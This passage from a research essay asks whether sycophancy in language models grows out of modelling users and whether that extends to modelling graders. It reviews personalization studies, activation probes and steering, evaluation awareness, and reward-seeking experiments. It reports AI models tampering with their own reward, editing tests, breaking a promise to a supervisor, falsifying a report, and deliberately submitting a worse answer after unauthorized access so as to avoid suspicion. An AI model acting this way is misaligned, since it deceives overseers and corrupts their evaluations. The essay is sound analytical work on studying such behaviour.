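The increase with the profile was largest for claims that a chatbot has feelings or a special bond with the user, though nobody's age or occupation bears on those claims. If credibility explained the whole effect, the increase should have been smallest there and largest for claims the profile gave evidence about, such as the user's own abilities. I take this as fairly good evidence that added credibility isn't the main reason, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues present the differences between kinds of claim as descriptive and didn't test them formally.

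The published example message also supports this. In it, a high-school student wants to build a college essay on a false statistic about campus housing and student mental health. The profile describes the user as a high-school student seeking advice on college applications, which the message already makes clear, and gives the model no reason to trust the statistic.

The comparison with the wrong profile also has a weakness, because the team chose the wrong person to be as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race. The student's message might come with a retired engineer's profile, which a model could reasonably ignore because it so plainly didn't fit. The profile of a different high-school student would have been a better control. If it raised agreement as much as the right profile did, the models would be responding to a type of user rather than to the details of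 an individual.

A more direct test would compare the user with a third party, as in the experiment proposed earlier for expertise. The user could write that her brother believes the statistic, and the profile could describe him.

### Conversation history without a profile

Past conversations had a smaller effect than profiles, and the effect doesn't look like tailoring. About 32,000 tokens of the matching person's earlier conversations raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 points, while the same amount from the most dissimilar person raised it by 2.2. If the models had been inferring who the user was and tailoring their answers, the matching person's history should have had the larger effect.

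The subject of the conversation did affect the rate. Mathematics, science and coding questions of the same total length lowered it by 1.5 points. When about a tenth of the text was personal conversation and the rest was technical, the rate still rose by 2.4 points. A small amount of personal talk may make a model more agreeable regardless of who the user is, much as unrelated conversations did for some models in the student experiment.

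Long histories also weakened the profile's effect. The profile added 7 points when it came directly before the message, 3.9 when a long technical conversation came in between, and 1.8 when that conversation was the user's own. The model may give less weight to text that is further back, or the user's own conversation may already contain most of the information in the profile. Some memory systems insert a profile next to each new question, the placement that had the largest effect here.

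These effects are probably larger than they would be in everyday use. Synthetic people express their preferences more plainly and consistently than real ones, and the messages were designed to invite agreement. All 14 models also answered with their reasoning modes turned off. The grader was somewhat strict, and in all 24 cases where it disagreed with the majority of human raters, it flagged a response they had accepted. The absolute rates are therefore less reliable than the differences between conditions.

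### Personalization in advice and debate

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, separated the tone of an answer from its substance. They gave nine models randomly generated personas with attributes such as age, gender, education and personality traits, but no instructions on how to use them. Another model compared each personalized answer with one given to the same question without the persona, and picked the answer that showed more of a given quality. A score of 50% means the persona made no difference.

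| Setting | More emotional validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Judging whether the user was at fault | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

The personas made answers warmer and more hedged in both settings, but they didn't make models more willing to accept the user's account of the problem. In personal advice, models questioned it much more often. The judgments of fault are particularly informative because both this study and Jain and colleagues' used cases in which the same Reddit forum had blamed the user. Personas left the models' assignment of blame unchanged, at 50.3%. The two studies used different models and measures, but the contrast strengthens the suspicion that an instruction to personalize caused much of the 45-point rise in Gemini.

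In debates, personalization also changed the substance of replies. A model argued for a position, and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed with it. The personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference between settings to the assistant's role. In their account, a model acting as an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the user's problem, while one acting as a peer uses them to keep the relationship pleasant.

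This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment didn't vary the role. The researchers sorted existing sets of questions into roles, and a debate about biofuel differs from a request for personal advice in many other ways. A simple test would be to ask a model the same question as an adviser and as a friend, and see whether the effect of the persona changes. More challenging advice also isn't always more independent of the user's profile. If a model tells a user that her real problem is her anxious personality, it rejects her framing but relies on a stereotype from her profile.

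With one Qwen model, the team tested whether any added text would have the same effect in debates as personal information. After the user disagreed, neutral text produced the more open reply in 50% of comparisons, while a list of demographic facts did so in 83.5%. The content of the personal information therefore matters, but which person it describes may matter little, since the personas were random and unrelated to the topic.

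That seems to conflict with the tiny effect of a wrong profile that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. I think most of the conflict comes from how the two effects were measured. Comparing two answers can detect a slight softening in tone, and a score of 83.5% measures how consistently the answers differed, not by how much. Inappropriate agreement occurs only when the model fails to challenge a bad claim. A random persona might therefore soften almost every answer without changing many verdicts.

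Results from longer debates fit this reading. In ten-round debates between two copies of the Qwen model, information about the opponent's persona didn't make the defending copy give up its position more often. The defender gave up more often only when the opponent based its arguments on personal experiences that matched the persona. This changed the arguments themselves, so the defender may have given in because the stories were persuasive, not to please its opponent.

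### Reading a user model from activations

All of this evidence comes from models' answers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside a model for information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old.

They needed conversations with known users, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model invent about 13,900 of them. At each layer of the network, the model represents its current position in a text as a list of 5,120 numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

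P(the user has the attribute) = σ(θ · x)

Here θ is the list of weights, and σ is the same conversion as in the regression on raters' choices. The team appended "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, to a conversation and trained the probe on the activations at the last word. On conversations it hadn't seen, the best probe was right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

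Since a probe can't show whether the model uses an attribute, Chen and colleagues also steered the model. They added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote its answer:

new x = x + N · v

The vector v points toward an attribute, such as high socioeconomic status, and N sets the strength of the push. The user's words stay the same. For each attribute, the team wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once pushed toward each of two contrasting groups, and GPT-4 tried to match each answer to its group. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions, while guessing would have got 50%.

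Those results came from a second set of probes, which the team trained on the user's last message without the appended sentence. These probes were slightly less accurate at identifying attributes (91% to 96%) but better at steering than the original probes, which steered successfully in 80% to 93% of cases. So the direction that best identifies an attribute isn't necessarily the one that most affects the answer, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model relies on the information it detects.

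Steering sometimes changed the facts the model gave as well as its style. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first mentioned direct and connecting flights. After it was steered toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### How well the probes read real people

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings during a chat and tried it with 19 people. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, and several participants were surprised by how well the chatbot seemed to know them.

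The figure is less impressive because the participants were similar. All 19 had university degrees, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. A dashboard that showed "adult, college-educated, female" to everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, so the user study can't show that the probes distinguish one real person from another.

The dashboard was sometimes wrong in the same way as the advice. One man who hadn't mentioned his gender got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed a female user. If the probe had been detecting information the model didn't use, its mistakes shouldn't have matched the model's. But the same feature of his messages could have caused both errors separately, so a few such cases don't establish that the model used the information the probe detected.

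### What wording alone can explain

A 2026 reanalysis found that wording alone predicted user attributes almost as well as probes did. This is unsurprising, because the language model that invented the conversations was told to make sure a male user's conversation reflected his gender. A model that follows this instruction will fill the text with stereotypically male topics and phrases, so a simple word count could pick out most of the men.

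Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But deeper layers also hold better summaries of what a text is about, so a probe for topic or style would improve in the same way.

The reanalysis shows that high probe accuracy alone isn't evidence that a model infers who the user is. The model may still do so, but a text-only model can only infer this from the words, so wording should predict whatever it infers. To test for such an inference, researchers need conversations in which the wording suggests a different kind of user from the one writing. For example, if Anna asks for a present for her husband and describes his truck and his fishing trips, a word count might classify the writer as a man, but a model that keeps track of who is speaking should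 not.

In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek and colleagues put stereotyped cues into controlled synthetic conversations, then examined the models' activations and their answers to questions about the user. The models inferred demographic attributes from the cues, and for some groups the inference persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. The user's statement should settle the question, so when the inference persists, the model is relying partly on a stereotype attached to the topic. Steering the activations toward the stated identity reduced the problem.

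Topics can stand in for demographics in real conversations too. Someone who asks about retirement income is likely to be older than someone who asks about a school prom, so a model that changes its tone with the topic will treat the two age groups differently even if it never represents anyone's age. The effect on users could be the same as if the model had inferred their age. The difference matters for the argument about tailoring, because a model that responds only to topics should give Anna and Ben identical answers once they ask the same question in a fresh conversation.

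### What remains of the steering results

The question was the same whichever way the model was steered, so wording can't explain why steering changed the answers. The reanalysis therefore casts less doubt on the steering results than on the probe accuracies. The activations contain directions that, when used for steering, make the model answer as it might answer a richer or poorer person.

The meaning of those directions is less certain. If the invented conversations with poor users often mentioned budgets and discounts, the direction for low socioeconomic status may partly mean "talk about saving money". Pushing the model in that direction would then make it suggest cheaper holidays without any belief about the user. GPT-4 would still match the answers to the right groups, because it would associate cheap holidays with poorer users.

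A push can also make a model do things it wouldn't ordinarily do, and the team applied theirs across ten layers, repeating it until the answer was complete. Their result shows that the direction can affect answers, but not that it does so in a normal conversation. Researchers could test this by removing the direction while leaving the conversations unchanged, as Kumar and Chopra did with their source and user components. If Anna's and Ben's answers on the minimum wage became more alike without the direction for political leaning, the model must have been using it. If the gap between their answers stayed the same, it came from something else.

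### Decoding, use and approval

The claim that a user's attributes can be decoded is the best supported, partly because researchers can ask the model directly instead of relying on probes. After two weeks of mostly ordinary requests, GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

Moderate evidence supports the claim that models use information about who the user is. The matching profile changed the answers of all 14 models, and the pattern across kinds of claim suggests that credibility wasn't the only reason. But an explicit profile gives the model much of what it would otherwise have to infer. When the model had to rely on conversation, the wrong person's history had about as much effect as the right one's. The result from the students is more promising, but it is a correlation.

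A model can act on what it infers about a user without doing so to gain approval, and some of the clearest changes in these studies would have annoyed the user. When the man who got the dress suggestions set his socioeconomic status to low and asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, the chatbot planned eight days. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male on the dashboard. Giving these users less would not have helped gain their approval, so the answers look more like stereotypes the model learned from text.

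If a model is seeking approval, its answers should depend on how much the user enjoys agreement, and two of the studies measured something close to this. Kelley and Riedl found that, in debates, personas rated as preferring validation had about 1.8 times the odds of getting the more open reply, enough to raise a score of 65% to 77%. They conclude that models adjust their sycophancy to what they infer the user wants. The same pattern could arise in a model that isn't seeking approval, because people usually speak more gently to someone who seems anxious or easily hurt, and a model trained on their conversations would learn to do so too.

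Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two models score how much each synthetic person wanted to be agreed with. The profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by roughly 1.7 for someone one standard deviation above the average score, and by roughly 1.5 for someone one standard deviation below. Most of the profile's effect therefore did not depend on how much the person wanted agreement. This fits poorly with the approval view, although the scores came from the same descriptions that shaped the messages, and the team treats the result as a reason for further study.

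A sharper experiment would hold users' politics fixed and vary only how much they like being agreed with. For example, two conservative users could have similar histories, except that one thanked the assistant whenever it corrected him and the other complained. Both would then ask about raising the minimum wage, on which neither had given an opinion. A model that associates conservatives with conservative answers should tell both the same thing. A model that tailors its answers to win approval should give the user who complained the case against a raise, and offer the other a serious argument for it.

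## Whether modeling the user extends to modeling the evaluator

An assistant relies on a guess about what someone wants whether it tailors its answer to a user's politics or to a grader's checklist. The continuity argument requires that a model that gets better at inferring what users want also gets better at inferring what its graders want. There is little evidence for this. Studies show that models reason about graders, and that some do so more as training goes on, but these studies almost never measure sycophancy.

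### When the user is also the evaluator

The evaluator in training is sometimes the user, but often it isn't.

| Who or what scores the answer | Is it the user? | What knowing the user's views is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A user who presses thumbs-up | Yes | It helps predict the score |
| A crowdworker rating replies to their own messages | Yes | It helps predict the score |
| An annotator reading someone else's conversation | No | Little, unless the annotator takes the user's side |
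| A preference model | No | It depends on whether the original raters rewarded matching the user |
| A language model with a rubric | No | It depends on the rubric |
| A program that runs tests on code | No | Usually nothing |
| A researcher testing a finished model | Only if the researcher plays the user | Nothing, unless the score affects later training |

When Anna rates the answers herself, tailoring them to her views is some evidence that the model is modeling its evaluator, but a model that had only learned to give progressive answers to progressives would behave the same way.

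When an annotator who values balance scores her own conversation with a model, tailoring the answers to her views lowers the score, so it is evidence against the model modeling its evaluator. Tailoring could still be a warning sign if skill at reading users carries over to reading graders, but that would need separate evidence.

The preference model and the rubric are harder cases, because either can reward tailoring without being the user. Pleasing the user is then the best way to satisfy the evaluator, and a model could learn to do it without representing the evaluator. Because something always computes the reward, training alone can't distinguish a model that tries to please users from one that tries to satisfy an evaluator that rewards pleasing them. Distinguishing them requires a later test in which the answer the user prefers differs from the one the evaluator rewards.

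### From political sycophancy to reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of transfer. The researchers trained language models on a sequence of tasks with increasingly exploitable rewards, beginning with political sycophancy, where a model earned reward by matching the user's politics. They then tested the models on tasks held out from training, where a model could interfere with the process that computed its reward.

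*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models rewrote their own reward function in less than 1% of held-out episodes, although nobody had trained them to do so. Retraining the models not to exploit the reward didn't eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless.

The result shows that a model that learns to exploit rewards in one setting can also do so in another that looks quite different. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the tampering appeared after training on a sequence of tasks, and the political stage was only the first. To measure what that stage contributed, researchers would compare a model trained on the full sequence with one that skipped the political stage and one trained on that stage alone.

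Such comparisons need many episodes when the behavior is this rare. A model that tampers once in 1,000 episodes on average will show no tampering in about 37% of 1,000-episode tests.

The final task also differs from tailoring because it doesn't involve another person's opinion. To tamper with a reward, a model has to identify something it can change that affects its score. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a habit of exploiting rewards can generalize than it is evidence that skill at modeling people can.

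Uuk and colleagues give the study a cautionary rating on all three of their measures of validity. Their main concern is that ordinary training may never contain such a sequence. They also count a second study as evidence of reward hacking, but it isn't a replication, because it examined reasoning models that exploited loopholes in tasks and didn't use the training sequence. Nobody seems to have repeated the sequence on a current model.

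### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change a model's beliefs about its grader and check whether its behavior changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, from a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

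They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. For one copy, the documents described an OpenAI code grader that favors single quotation marks and users who favor double ones. For the other copy, they described the reverse. No document showed a model acting on these preferences, so neither copy had an example to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the team calculated:

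gap = logit R(grader wants X, user wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, user wants X)

R is the share of programs with feature X, and logit converts a share to log-odds. A positive gap means the model favors the grader over the user.

Giving the two parties opposing preferences matters because a model's beliefs about one party affect its beliefs about the other. In preliminary tests, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model given only the information that conservative economists will grade its answer might infer that Anna is conservative too.

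The team applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three neutral features of coding style on 14 coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew over the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

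The small change in those other gaps may be the most relevant result for the continuity argument. The team included European law as a party that a coding model has little reason to follow. If training had improved a general skill at serving other people's preferences, the model should also have shifted toward users relative to the law, and it barely did. But the users in these documents were software developers worldwide, so the model didn't have to infer anything about an individual, and the test could have missed a growing tendency to tailor. The rise in grader-following was also uneven, clear on two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two.

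A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To get access to a file-editing tool, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it, but it then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the log-odds gap calculated from the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
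|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before the team fine-tuned it on any documents. The documents therefore made a dishonest model mostly honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, rather than teaching an honest model to lie. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

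None of this is sycophancy, because nobody in these tasks states an opinion or hopes for praise, and in the coding tests a reward-seeking model does the opposite of what users want. The experiment shows that a model can come to follow its grader more during reinforcement learning without flattering users, though it covers only one run of one model family.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one party. The version trained to please users sided with them against the grader more than the original model did, so learning to please users didn't make it please graders. However, its training examples included conflicts in which it chose the user over the grader, so it had been trained to treat the two differently.

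The other check used two models from Redwood Research that had learned to edit the tests for their code. On a set of short programming tasks, the test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The test-editing version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. Of the later results, this comes closest to Denison and colleagues' finding, since a narrow exploit again accompanied a broader tendency to produce what graders reward. But the training started with code, so the result doesn't show whether starting with political flattery would have the same effect.

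### Recognizing a test

Much of the evidence people cite for evaluator modeling is about evaluation awareness, which is a weaker property. A model may detect that it is being tested without representing what the grader wants, or it may represent this without acting on it.

In a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI on training models not to scheme, evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental reinforcement learning run. The study was about covert misbehavior, so the rise doesn't show whether the model became more or less sycophantic as it noticed tests more often.

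Two studies of model size reach different conclusions. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed the average difference in activations between prompts that resembled a test and those that resembled ordinary use, then used this difference as a direction for sorting 400 other prompts. The direction separated the two kinds better in larger models, following a power law.

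Chaudhary and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis because they suspected that the models had seen test data in training. The Qwen models also didn't follow the trend. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen models and tested more sizes per family. Separation in Qwen2.5, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the Gemma models to classify the prompts, the smallest got 77% right and the largest 51%.

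The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3. But they show that a trend across families can hide very different trends within them. Both studies report the score from each model's best layer. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck, which would exaggerate an upward trend. As with the probes for user attributes, a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones may be detecting little more than differences in wording. Neither study includes a user whose views the model could flatter.

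Uuk and colleagues are even more skeptical. Of the eight properties they reviewed, situational awareness was the only one that the evidence suggested was absent, and the strongest study of it was negative. However, their review only covers models released up to mid-2025, and the evidence from newer models is different.

### Reasoning about graders during training

Højmark and colleagues summarize findings from three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their output to satisfy it. A monitor of the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

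In one incident, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was predicting what would make a checker suspicious, which goes beyond noticing that it was being tested.

The Claude Fable 5 result is the most informative, because Anthropic intervened on the model. Probes showed that the model represented environments with easily exploited rewards differently from others, and increasingly so during training. Steering it away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. If that result holds, the representation was helping the model score well, which neither a probe nor a written remark can establish.

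The comparable evidence for OpenAI's models comes from o3 checkpoints, which reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to elicit such reasoning. In one selected example, the user asked for an odd number. A note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late checkpoint chose to satisfy the grader.

These reports don't compare how much a model reasons about its graders with how sycophantic it is. The relationship could even be negative. If Anthropic's graders penalize flattery, a model that gets better at working out what they want should flatter users less. So models may be modeling their evaluators more even as developers report lower sycophancy scores for new releases.

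### Telling a model who will judge it

The simplest experiment would be to tell a model who will grade its answer and measure whether its sycophancy changes. Existing studies cover only parts of this experiment.

In the bachelor's thesis *The Impact of Stated Reasoning Monitoring on Sycophantic Response Tendencies in LLMs*, Ruesink (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 26B trivia questions from Sharma and colleagues' test. In one condition, each prompt ended with "Your reasoning steps will be monitored." This sentence had no significant effect on how often the model changed its answer to match the user's opinion, but it made the model's tone toward that opinion more neutral.

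The change in tone might mean that the model expected a monitor to prefer neutrality. It might also be a reaction to the sentence's formality, and a control prompt with an equally formal but irrelevant sentence would help distinguish the two. The unchanged answers are weak evidence, because the model got 92.6% of the questions right without any opinion in the prompt, and most of its answers would have been hard to change. The prompt also included no information about who was monitoring or what they preferred.

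The study of political bias audits mentioned earlier comes closer to politics, but the researchers changed who was asking the questions. The supposed auditor was also the user, so the design can't separate modeling the evaluator from modeling the user.

In one version of their coding experiment, Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints moved toward the grader's preferred style, but the later checkpoint no longer moved consistently further than the earlier one, as it had when the beliefs about the grader came from documents. Adding one line to a user's prompt changed GPT-5.5's clear lean toward the grader into a slight lean away from it.

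They think the most likely reason is that the later checkpoint reasoned more about the evaluation itself, usually at such length that its final choice is hard to trace to any one consideration. Clear cases of a model recognizing a test and going against the stated grader were rare. In one of them, the late o3 checkpoint worked out that the grader wanted double quotation marks, suspected that the real test was whether it would put OpenAI's leadership first, and used single ones. Such a model ignores the grader named in the prompt because it is trying to satisfy the researchers behind the test, so finding no response to a named grader doesn't rule out evaluator modeling. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which may have reduced its response.

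### Varying the user and the grader separately

A decisive experiment would give the user and the grader separate political identities. Anna or Ben asks whether the state should raise its minimum wage, and a panel of progressive or conservative economists grades the answer. Write S(u, g) for the stance of the answer with user u and grader g, where P is progressive and C is conservative:

- user effect = ½[S(C, P) + S(C, C) − S(P, P) − S(P, C)]
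- grader effect = ½[S(P, C) + S(C, C) − S(P, P) − S(C, P)]

The invented scores below use the earlier scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

| User | Grader | Model that follows the user | Model that follows the grader | Model that follows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | Progressive | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Progressive | Conservative | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Conservative | Progressive | +4 | −4 | 0 |
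| Conservative | Conservative | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| **User effect** | | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| **Grader effect** | | 0 | 8 | 4 |

All three models give the same answers when the user and the grader share a political view, which is always the case when users grade their own conversations.

Researchers would run the test on small and large models from one family, before and after feedback training. The next table gives invented results for the simplest form of each view, assuming the graders in training were not the users.

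| Version | Approval view: user effect, grader effect | Text-prediction view: user effect, grader effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Large base model | 1, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Small model after feedback training | 3, 1 | 3, 1.5 |
| Large model after feedback training | 1, 7 | 6, 4.5 |

On the approval view, feedback training makes a capable model respond more to the description of the grader and less to the description of the user. On the text-prediction view, a large base model already responds to both descriptions, because people write differently for different readers and judges. Feedback training, on this view, amplifies both responses in the same proportion.

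One version of the experiment should describe the grader in the prompt and another only in training documents, because a text predictor could also respond to a grader named in the prompt.

One easy control would be a version of the prompt describing a panel that will read the answer but not score it. If this shifts the answer as much as a scoring panel does, the model is writing for an audience and the reward is irrelevant. Researchers should also ask each model separately what the user and the panel would prefer, as in the test of model size proposed earlier. Base models need a different format, and Yang and colleagues gave theirs a plain question to complete instead of a chat.

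The program that measures the stance of the answers must be separate from the grader that the model knows about, and it must stay the same throughout, because different judges can score the same answers differently. *FIGS* (2026), a study of how to score sycophancy in conversations, rescored 400 exchanges with a different model as judge, and the number counted as sycophantic fell from 93 to 40.

### One growing skill or several

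Suppose the experiment found that both effects increase with model size. One interpretation is that larger models are better at working out what somebody wants and supplying it, and that they apply this single skill first to users and later to graders. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) comes close to this interpretation. It attributes greater sycophancy in larger models to their better inference of users' hidden biases and treats sycophancy as one form of reward exploitation, but it asserts this without testing it.

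On the other reading, modeling the user and modeling the evaluator are separate abilities, and both improve because larger models are better at most things. Training a model to do one would then not make it better at the other.

Training one ability and measuring the other would help decide between them. Researchers could reward a model for matching users' unstated politics and then measure its grader effect on questions from users whose politics it doesn't know. The results below are again invented.

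| Extra training | One skill: user effect, grader effect | Separate skills: user effect, grader effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Reward for matching users | 8, 5 | 8, 2 |
| The same amount of reward on an unrelated task | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

Training in the opposite direction, by penalizing a model for tailoring its answers to users, would be less informative because its user effect should fall on either reading. A model with one general skill can learn that this grader penalizes tailoring and keep the skill for use on graders. This is Cotra's point about better raters, and so a developer who removes political sycophancy hasn't necessarily weakened whatever worries proponents of the continuity argument. Denison and colleagues' retraining, which failed to eliminate the tampering, is also compatible with both readings.

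The o3 results fit separate development better, since the model became much more responsive to graders but hardly more responsive to users. The test-editing models and the tampering experiment suggest that different ways of exploiting a reward have something in common. Both could be true if models use one general ability to infer preferences, and training determines whose preferences they act on. In that case, a model trained mostly on automatically graded tasks could become very good at satisfying graders without ever being sycophantic to its users.
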